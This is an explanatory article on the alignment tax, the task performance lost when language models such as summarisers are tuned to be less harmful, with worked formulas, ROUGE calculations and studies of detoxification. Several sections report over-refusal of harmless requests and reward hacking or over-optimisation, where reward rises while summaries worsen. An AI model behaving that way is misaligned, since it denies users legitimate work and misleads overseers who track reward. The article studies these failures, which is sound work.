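# Measuring what harmlessness tuning costs a task-specific language model

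## What harmlessness tuning is and what its cost means

Harmlessness tuning is further training that developers give a language model to make its output less toxic, dangerous or otherwise harmful. Many language models do a single job, such as summarising customer calls, translating posts or answering patients' questions. Users judge these task-specific models by how well they do that job, and harmlessness tuning can make them worse at it. Researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax.

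What counts as harm is less settled. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that a harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory output and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. This definition suits a chatbot, but a summariser or translator passes on other people's words, so its output has to include a threat if the source does. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran into a similar problem while building InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They asked their paid labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it took too much guessing about how people would use the text.

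### From pretraining to a task model

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, training it only to predict the next token. This gives it broad knowledge of language and some skill at many tasks. To turn it into a dialogue summariser, for example, they collect dialogues with good human-written summaries and continue training on those pairs. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The probability that the model gives to an output *y* when it receives an input *x* is written π(*y* | *x*). SFT adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that training can change, to raise this probability for the example summaries.

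Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length account of its stages. Harmlessness tuning usually comes late in post-training, when the model can already do its task, so the tuning can reduce that ability.

### Three ways to make the model less harmful

The simplest method is more SFT, with safe answers or refusals as the examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions written by people to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Adding too many led to over-refusal, in which the models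 turned down harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones.

The effects of harmlessness tuning also depend on the other data in the training mixture. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes six training runs of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, all with the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers. Only the share of general data changed, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell as the share rose to 50%, but safety began to decline at 40%. Each result comes from one run and at most a few dozen test items, so the exact turning points are unreliable. The form of the safe answers also matters. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that, in experiments on models that reason at length before answering, training on bare refusals restored more safety than training on safe answers with reasoning, but reduced reasoning accuracy more.

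Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The model writes an output, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In detoxification, which is harmlessness tuning aimed at abusive or hateful language, the scorer can be a classifier that rates how toxic a text is. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example in the software company's documentation, applies the method to models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters by feeding them toxic prompts. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, PPO training tries to maximise

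$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *D* is the collection of training inputs, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, with parameters θ, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs and the model's outputs for them. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the outputs of the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the model in training assigns more probability to outputs that were unlikely under the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. With β at 0.02, an output that has become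 ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.046, from its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. In a summariser, the penalty also helps keep the summary faithful to the dialogue. A toxicity classifier that reads only the summary gives the same reward whether or not the two match, so only the penalty, by keeping the model close to its old behaviour, ties the summary to its source. This constraint can be weak. On the smallest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to a hundred times its default and still could not fully recover the reading-comprehension scores lost under PPO. Mixing pretraining text into the updates, a variant they call PPO-ptx, worked better.

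Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh outputs during training. Its data are pairs: for one input *x*, a preferred output *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected output *y<sub>l</sub>*, for instance a civil summary and an abusive one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

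*D* is now the set of pairs, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *h*(*y*) measures how far the model has raised or lowered the probability of an output since tuning began. At the start, *h* is zero for both outputs and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as *h* for the preferred output increases relative to *h* for the rejected one.

The loss comes from the same penalised objective that PPO maximises. The model that maximises this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> × exp(*r*/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the input. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. The extra term cancels in that difference, which leaves a loss written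 in terms of the model's own probabilities.

Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected outputs, training can succeed by making rejected outputs less likely without making preferred ones more likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured this in a small model for queries about company filings, using a DPO variant with an added SFT term on the preferred answers. Over 96% of the gap came from making rejected text less likely. If the summaries a developer rejects are the ones that report abuse accurately, training will make accurate reports less likely.

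### The alignment tax and its baseline

The alignment tax is a difference between two scores:

$$\text{tax}=S(\text{model before};\,T)-S(\text{model after};\,T)$$

where *S* is a stated measure and *T* a stated test set. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the same form. A positive number is a loss and a negative number a gain, though some papers, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) among them, record any gain as no tax. Gains do occur. Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of programming problems. Their smaller models wrote worse code as a result, and their two largest wrote better code. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and task performance together, and does not support assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

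The definition of the tax must specify the test set, because one training run can reduce performance by different amounts on different tasks. Yuan's preference pairs favoured long analytical answers and had no safety content. After DPO, the model lost 0.55 points at extracting three fields from a filing, 3.52 points at writing structured tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries under one of five short labels. The definition must also specify the scoring method. Partway through training, exact-match scoring put extraction accuracy at about 62%, because the model had changed how it wrote section names, such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Scoring that accepted these variants put accuracy at about 99%.

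The tax also depends on which earlier model the tuned model is compared with. This can be the pretrained model, the task model just before harmlessness tuning, or a copy of that task model given the same amount of extra training on neutral data. Ouyang and colleagues published enough scores to compare the first two. On SQuADv2, a test of answering questions from a passage, GPT-3 scored 64.30 with no worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model 57.67 and the final InstructGPT model 59.85. The tax is therefore 4.45 points measured from GPT-3, but −2.18 points, a gain, measured from the SFT model. InstructGPT's training aimed more at following instructions than at harmlessness, but the tax is calculated the same way.

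Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with neutral training in *The Poison of Alignment*. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on chat data twice, once with the refusals and other evasive "aligned" answers and once with them removed.

| Benchmark | Pretrained | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals | Tax against pretrained | Tax against tuning without refusals |
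|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 | 0.31 | 3.68 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 | −2.24 | 1.41 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 | 8.96 | 5.49 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 | 4.87 | 3.05 |

Comparison with the pretrained baseline hides nearly all of the loss on MMLU and makes the loss on BBH look like a gain. On DROP and HumanEval, it overstates the loss from the refusals because it includes damage that the chat data caused even without them. The unit of measurement also needs stating. Bekbayev and colleagues describe the HumanEval difference as 33%, which is 3.05 points, or five problems out of 164. Their control is also flawed, because removing the aligned answers removed about a third of the data, so the two runs differ in quantity as well as in kind. A cleaner control would replace the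 refusals with ordinary examples.

For somebody with a working task model, the natural baseline is that model just before harmlessness tuning, because users will notice how the tuned model differs from it. Comparison with a neutral control shows whether the harmlessness data caused the change or any further training would have. The pretrained model is a poor baseline here because it has never learned the task, so the gain from task SFT would hide any loss from the later tuning. Papers do not always use the baseline they define. Sun and colleagues name the pretrained model in their formula, but their results table starts from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

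### Costs beyond a lower score

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike treats the drop in performance as one of three taxes. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and one aligned well enough to release. Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT work, roughly guessed its development cost at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's, and added that aligning a model a tenth of the size would have taken similar effort. If so, the development tax is proportionally largest for small models that do a single job. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise counts the difficulty of implementing a safety method as part of its tax.

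Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing, at the time of use, brings the tuned model back to its old score. If the model needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. For example, if it matches its old score only when it writes two answers and a selector keeps the better one, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. Counting only the three additional answers, as in the two-answer example, would give 30%; 40% fits if the four answers come on top of a failed first attempt.

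This unit is easier to convert into money than a three-point fall on a benchmark. It assumes that more attempts bring the old quality back and that there is a way to pick out the best attempt. The first assumption fails when a tuned model refuses a certain kind of request every time, because no number of attempts will recover the answer.

### Faithfulness, coverage and usefulness

A score for a summary can track several different qualities. Take an invented email to a delivery company:

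> I ordered a boiler part on 3 March and it still hasn't come. When I asked your driver Dean about it he called me a stupid cow. I want my £140 back by Friday. If I don't get it I'm coming to the depot to break his jaw.

The summary is for a manager who has to decide on the refund and keep the depot staff safe. A good summary would report the missing part, the insult, the demand for £140 by Friday and the threat to break Dean's jaw.

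Faithfulness means that the output says only what its source supports and does not alter what the source says. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that reaches the output. Usefulness is how well the output helps users do what they came to do. A bad summary can fall short on these measures in different ways.

| Fault | What the summary says | Faithfulness | Coverage | Usefulness |
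|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | "I can't help with abusive or violent content." | Intact | Lost | Lost |
| Omits the threat | "A part ordered on 3 March has not arrived. The customer says Dean insulted her and wants £140 back by Friday." | Intact | Damaged | Damaged |
| Softens the threat | The same, plus: "Otherwise she will come to the depot to speak to Dean." | Damaged | Largely intact | Damaged |
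| Reverses the threat | The same, plus: "She says Dean has threatened to break her jaw." | Damaged | Largely intact | Damaged |

The refusal is faithful only because it makes no claim about the email. Coverage in the last two rows is a matter of judgement, since a reader checking only for topics would find the depot visit in one and a threat of violence in the other. The fault lies in how the summaries describe them. All four outputs are less useful as a result, but to different degrees. A manager who sees a refusal knows to open the email and loses a minute. The other three look like finished work, so the manager has no warning that anything is wrong and, after reading the reversed summary, may well discipline Dean.

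A toxicity classifier that reads only the summary would probably rate the refusal, the omission and the softened version above the accurate one, since none of them mentions a broken jaw. PPO with that reward therefore trains the model towards all three. The reversed version keeps the violent words and gains little reward, so it is more likely to come from a general loss of skill than from the reward.

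Evaluators can use three kinds of methods to detect such faults. Reference-overlap metrics, such as ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. Factual-consistency scorers are models that check whether the source supports the statements in the output. In human evaluation, people rate or compare the outputs. Sometimes an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade other models' outputs, replaces the human evaluators.

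## A dialogue summariser tuned to be less toxic

In an exercise from the online course *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, students take a working dialogue summariser and use PPO to make its summaries less toxic. Several students have published their results since 2023. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernando, 2023) gives the fullest account, including the code, its printed output and summaries from before and after tuning.

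### The set-up

The summariser is FLAN-T5-base, a Google model with about 248 million parameters. Students download a version already fine-tuned on DialogSum, a dataset of everyday conversations that Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in *DialogSum* (2021). According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for DIALOGSum Corpus*, it holds 13,460 dialogues with manually written summaries. Most speakers appear only as Person1 and Person2. The exercise keeps training dialogues of 200 to 1,000 characters and splits them into 8,017 for detoxification and 2,005 for testing.

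PPO changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's original large ones. A 768 × 768 matrix in the model holds 589,824 numbers. Its adapter is the product of a 768 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 768 matrix, which together hold 49,152. The exercise attaches adapters to 72 such matrices, so training adjusts about 3.5 million parameters, or 1.4% of the 251 million in the model and adapters combined.

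The reward comes from a hate-speech classifier that Meta AI built on RoBERTa, an older language model. For each text, the classifier produces two raw scores, one for "nothate" and one for "hate", and a standard formula turns these into probabilities. The exercise uses the raw "nothate" score as the reward. In Fernando's demonstration, a sentence reporting that someone didn't like a film scores 3.11. One reporting that someone called the film "terrible, dumb and stupid" scores −0.69, and the classifier gives it a 74% probability of being hate.

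Training stops after ten PPO steps of 16 dialogues each. This takes about 15 minutes and uses 160 dialogues, 2% of those set aside for training. In Fernando's log, the KL divergence from the frozen reference model is 29.3 at the first step. It should be close to zero, because the two models should still be identical at that point, so the log is a poor measure of how far the tuning moved the model. The cause may be that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was active in one copy and not the other.

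### A rise in toxicity that may be chance

Fernando measured toxicity as the classifier's probability of "hate", averaged over 11 test dialogues. The average rose 46%, from 0.030 before detoxification to 0.043 afterwards, but 11 dialogues are too few to show a change in either direction.

The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary between dialogues, was 0.034 before tuning and 0.066 after. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, called its standard error, follows from these figures. If the two sets of scores are independent, it is

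$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0336^2+0.0658^2}{10}}\approx 0.023$$

The divisor is 10 instead of 11 because the code's formula for the standard deviation slightly understates the spread in a small sample. The observed rise of 0.014 is 0.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. Two standard errors either side of the observed rise is a range from a fall of 0.033 to a rise of 0.060. That range includes a fall of 0.030, which would have removed all the toxicity the classifier had measured, so the result doesn't rule out complete success.

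The model summarised the same 11 dialogues before and after tuning, which could make the comparison more precise. If the same dialogues scored high both times, some of the variation cancels out. Fernando did not print the individual scores, so the size of this effect is unknown. However, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.011 and 0.021, so even if the scores were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.010, and the rise would be only 1.3 standard errors.

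Other students' results vary just as much. Ryan, in *Feedback on Lab 3*, ran the exercise twice and got a 20% fall followed by a 69% rise. Chris, in *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, reported a 64% rise, and another student replied with a 56% rise. *fine tune flan T5 gen ai rlhf ppo* (2023) reported a 74% rise. Including the results in two more forum threads, *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification* and *Lab 3*, toxicity rose in nine of twelve runs. People with a disappointing result have more reason to post it, so this is weak evidence that the exercise tends to increase toxicity.

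The scores before training ranged from 0.018 to 0.038, although the students started from the same model and, unless they altered the code, tested it on the same dialogues. Random variation in the summaries therefore shifted the average by as much as 0.020, more than the change in Fernando's run.

### Faults in the design

The dialogues are about hats, contracts and directions to a bakery, and contain little toxicity to remove. Hugging Face used the same classifier and kind of reward in its detoxification example, but trained on toxic prompts and tested on 400 others. For its 2.7-billion-parameter model, average toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092, which is about five standard errors by the calculation above. For the 6-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.170 to 0.151, which is less than one standard error.

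The classifier also scores the dialogue and the summary as one text, in both training and testing. The dialogue is usually much longer and tuning cannot change it, so it dilutes any effect the summary has on the score. If a customer's email contains threats, the combined text may score as hateful even if the summary is mild.

Using one classifier as both reward and evaluator creates a different problem, because training won't penalise any kind of abuse the classifier fails to recognise, and the test won't reveal it. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Let the Models Respond*, where they detoxified two chat models using a reward from a similar RoBERTa classifier but measured the results with Perspective API, a separate toxicity scorer from the company Jigsaw. On 5,549 toxic prompts, the rate of toxic replies fell from 0.13 to 0.10 in one model and from 0.10 to 0.08 in the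 other. This kind of reward can therefore reduce toxicity as measured by a separate scorer, at least in chat models.

The reward code in the exercise also appears to have a mistake. The training loop takes the first score in the classifier's output as the "nothate" score, but the software lists the higher score first, which is the "hate" score when the classifier considers the text hateful. Fernando's printed examples show this reordering. The sentence about the "terrible, dumb and stupid" film should receive a reward of −0.69 but would receive +0.37 in the loop, and a more hateful sentence would receive a higher reward. With such mild dialogues, the mistake probably affects few summaries. On abusive dialogues, it would reward the model for the texts that the exercise is meant to discourage. The test looks up the "hate" score by name, so the mistake does not affect the reported averages.

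Another fault is that the model writes its summaries by sampling at random from its whole vocabulary, including very unlikely words. This adds noise to the comparison and produces nonsense, such as "might consider a pig for Amanda" in a summary of a conversation about hats. The test dialogues also come from DialogSum's training portion, so the summariser may have seen them, with their reference summaries, when it first learned the task.

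Most importantly for measuring an alignment tax, the exercise does not score the model on its task after tuning, so students can only judge the summaries by reading them. The student who started *Lab 3* thought the summaries had become worse. In *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results*, another suspected reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Fernando's figures give this little support, since the reward rose for only eight of the twenty dialogues he compared and fell for the other twelve.

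One of those eight does show how a summary can lose content and gain reward. In the dialogue, two people come home to find that someone has broken in. The summary from before tuning is garbled but mentions the break-in. The summary from after tuning instead says that the pair open a window and find the television, the stereo and other items "borrowed". The reward rose from 2.14 to 2.34. This may be chance, since each model's summary is a single random sample, but the reward does not penalise such a change.

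### Scoring the lost-luggage summaries with ROUGE

ROUGE, the usual reference-overlap metric for summaries, would have been easy to add. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary and the reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

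$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{shared}}{\text{number in summary}+\text{number in reference}}$$

For ROUGE-2, the numbers are of pairs instead of words.

One of Fernando's examples is short enough to score by hand. A woman at an airport says her flight landed 15 minutes ago and everyone else has collected their luggage, but hers has not come through. A member of staff offers to check whether there is more to come. The two summaries can be split into matching parts.

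| Part | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Person1's flight got in 15 minutes ago | Person1's flight got in 15 minutes ago |
| Problem | but hers isn't there yet. | but the others haven't picked up her luggage. |
| Response | Person2 will check. | Person2 will try to find out if there is anything else to do. |

Neither summary is good. The earlier one never mentions luggage, so "hers" seems to refer to a flight. The later one mentions luggage but confuses whose was collected with whose is missing. In the dialogue, the other passengers have their bags and the woman's is lost, but a reader of the summary would think the others were supposed to collect hers. About 20 of the later summary's 28 words also occur in the dialogue, so a simple check for shared words would not expose the error.

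Here is an illustrative reference summary, not taken from DialogSum: "Person1's luggage is missing. Person2 will find out if there is any more." It has 13 words. DialogSum's references can be just as short. One shown on Hugging Face, for a dialogue about a taxi fare, has nine.

The later summary shares nine words with this reference: *Person1's*, *luggage*, *is*, *Person2*, *will*, *find*, *out*, *if* and *there*. The reference contains *is* twice, but the summary has it only once, so it counts once. The summary has 28 words and the reference has 13, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 9 / (28 + 13), or 0.44. The texts share five adjacent pairs, from "Person2 will" to "there is", out of 27 in the summary and 12 in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 5 / (27 + 12), or 0.26. The nine shared words are in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.44.

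The table adds a third version, in which "the others haven't" becomes "she hasn't". This small change makes the statement about the luggage true.

| Summary | Words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 15 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| After tuning | 28 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| After tuning, with the error corrected | 27 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Correcting the error raises ROUGE-1 by just 0.01, and only because the corrected version is one word shorter. ROUGE gives no special weight to the words that determine who did what.

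The choice of reference has a much larger effect. Another acceptable reference would be "Person1's flight got in 15 minutes ago but her luggage isn't there yet. Person2 will check." The earlier summary scores 0.90 on ROUGE-1 against this reference, and the later summary scores 0.59. The alignment tax on this dialogue is therefore −0.15 (a gain) with the first reference and 0.31 (a loss) with the second. Averaging over many dialogues reduces the influence of any one reference, but ROUGE can still fail to detect a consistent tendency to mix up the people in a dialogue.

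Dialogue summarisers make this kind of mistake even without detoxification. Chen and colleagues list coreference, working out which person or thing a word refers to, among the difficulties of the task. *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization* (2021) marked "wrong reference" as one of four common errors and reduced it by up to 45% by giving models explicit coreference information. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) applies a more detailed scheme to summaries of 192 dialogues, covering invented content, missing content and errors in narrative perspective.

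Higher ROUGE scores do not guarantee fewer of these errors. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) checked summaries of chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. Three models designed to improve on a baseline had higher ROUGE scores than it did but made more factual errors. About 17% of the human-written references also contained factual errors, so a faithful summary can lose points for differing from a wrong reference.

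A detoxified summariser can also leave out the main point without saying anything false. In *Flan-T5 (base-sized) Dialogue Summarization with reduced toxicity using RLAIF*, DeathReaper0965 describes a similar model trained on SAMSum and warns that its outputs may be short and occasionally miss the important message. In an example on the same page, Dean tells Scott that he feels sick, and they work out that a Chinese dinner may be to blame. The model's summary is "Dean ate breakfast at Coffee Lovers' yesterday and Chinese from TaoTao for dinner." This is faithful to the dialogue but omits Dean's illness. The page gives no summary from before detoxification, so the tuning may not be responsible for the omission.

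### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Toxicity classifiers often mistake harmless text for abuse. The classifier in the exercise gave a 74% probability of hate to a report that someone had a low opinion of a film. A faithful summary might need to include such a report. These errors are more serious when they affect some groups more than others. Two studies from 2021 examined this disparity in models that continue a piece of text.

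Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced the problem to the examples that classifiers learn from. The people who label these examples often misread African-American English as toxic. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples. Classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and these words with toxicity, and detoxification steers models away from them.

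Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method, PPLM, uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The researchers also compared tweets with equivalent content in African-American and White-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest setting of another method, GeDi. They acknowledge that part of the overall rise in perplexity came from training the methods on online comments and testing them on tweets, but that does not explain why the rise was so much larger for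 African-American English.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar declines in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. One method was to remove from the training data documents that Perspective API rated as toxic. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The larger figure is more relevant to a summariser that has to understand abusive messages.

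They also asked people to judge the models' outputs. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective API still rated as probably toxic were harmless according to these raters. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's outputs with toxicity scores above 0.5. Further tuning to lower those scores might just teach a model to avoid the subject. Automatic scores also exaggerated the difference between dialects. Before filtering, Perspective API detected at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 72% of prompts in African-American English and 59% of those in White-aligned English. Human ratings of toxicity were almost the same for both dialects, at 0.11 and 0.10.

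Average loss can conceal this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can rise when a filter discards some of a model's outputs. Suppose the filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then reduce the probability of any text to no less than ε times its old value. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

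If a filter blocks nine out of ten texts about female actors and accepts everything else, ε is 0.1. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.023 per token, compared with the unfiltered model's loss of about 2.4 per token on ordinary web text. The model would produce far fewer texts about female actors, but its average loss would barely change. A summariser's average score could likewise hide poor summaries for customers who write in a minority dialect, unless evaluators score those customers' dialogues separately.

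*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes these problems as unsolved and warns that detoxification can still suppress legitimate dialect and language about identity. Its evidence for losses of fluency, diversity and identity-related language comes from work from 2021, including both of the studies above, and it reports no new experiments, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Dan and colleagues expect greater harm in languages with little training data, where detoxified models may drift towards generic or English-like phrasing. They call for benchmarks that measure how well a model preserves style and cultural content as well as how far its toxicity falls.

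## Summarisers tuned on human preferences and judged by readers

The course exercise did not test whether readers preferred the tuned summaries. OpenAI had made that question central to a much larger project in 2020, two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to train summarisers on a reward learned from people's choices between summaries. This preference tuning aimed for better summaries rather than less toxic ones. It matters here because the training method is the same and people judged the model both before and after tuning.

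### Collecting the comparisons

The summarisers had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They worked on posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often add a short summary to a long post. SFT on these summaries produced the starting models. The researchers kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the influence of length. More than half of the 123,169 posts were about relationships.

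Labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In an earlier, similar project, the labellers' idea of a good summary had differed from the researchers'. This time the team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

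The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained a reward model on them to score summaries. A summary that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The team then used PPO, with the usual KL penalty, to train the summariser to write higher-scoring summaries.

### A gain for readers and a loss on ROUGE

Labellers preferred the smaller tuned model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The larger tuned model won about 70% of its comparisons.

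The tuned models also wrote longer summaries, which readers may prefer because they cover more. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the larger model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

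Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy (faithfulness to the post), coherence (how easily the summary reads on its own) and overall quality. Tuning improved all four, coverage the most. The larger model received the top overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% before tuning, so the alignment tax on that measure is −25 percentage points.

The effect of the same tuning on ROUGE depended on how the models chose each token. The tuned models scored slightly below the SFT models when both always chose the most likely next token, but higher when both sampled more randomly.

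Tuning also made ROUGE less informative. When labellers compared two summaries from an SFT model, the higher ROUGE score matched their choice about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the tuned model, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A metric that works tolerably before tuning may therefore fail after it.

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team could not spend as many hours on writing better example summaries for an SFT control. Some of the gain may come from the extra human work and not from the use of comparisons.

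### Quality falls when the reward is pursued too far

Stiennon and colleagues also found reward over-optimisation when they trained a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with the posters' own. As the models moved further from the SFT model, their win rate at first rose, as the reward model predicted, then fell while the predicted win rate stayed high. For the models furthest from the SFT model, the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

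The final models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their SFT models. One over-optimised model reached 250, and its summaries were long and full of odd phrases, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

This happened because the reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries and was unreliable outside it. Training that optimises heavily for such a reward will exploit its errors. The reward model was good at detecting reversed roles, with the larger version scoring the original summary above a role-reversed copy 97% of the time. That reversal would barely change a ROUGE score, as the lost-luggage summaries showed. But the reward model favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

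When a summariser is tuned on human preferences, the reward can keep rising after the summaries have started to get worse, so a developer who watches only the reward won't know when to stop. The same pattern is likely in detoxification, because a toxicity classifier that scores the output without the source is a much cruder reward than one based on human preferences.

### Choosing, rating and checking facts

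Asking readers to choose between two summaries is simple, but it doesn't show why they chose one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a bride without a mother worries that trying on wedding dresses will make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, but it also covered her problems with the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four labellers chose the first and three the second, but the vote count doesn't show that the first summary was less accurate and covered more.

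Separate ratings should expose such trade-offs, but readers find it hard to rate one quality without being influenced by another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As a check, the study included some answers written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch did not affect whether the facts were true.

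A different group gave the same outputs a single overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score most, much more than factual errors or misreporting the source did. Overall preference is therefore good for detecting over-refusal but poor for detecting lost faithfulness.

A more objective method is to break the important content into single facts and check for each one. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used this method to build RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 human judgements of summaries from 28 systems. The researchers wrote a list of facts from each reference summary. Crowdworkers then decided whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Coverage is

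$$f=\frac{\text{number of listed facts in the summary}}{\text{number of facts on the list}}$$

The angry email to the delivery company, for example, contains seven facts: the customer ordered a part on 3 March; it has not arrived; Dean insulted her; she wants £140 back; she wants it by Friday; otherwise she will come to the depot; and she will break Dean's jaw there. In the last column below, the threat to break Dean's jaw counts as four facts because it matters most to the manager.

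| Summary | Facts present | Coverage | Coverage with the threat weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 of 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Omits the threat | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
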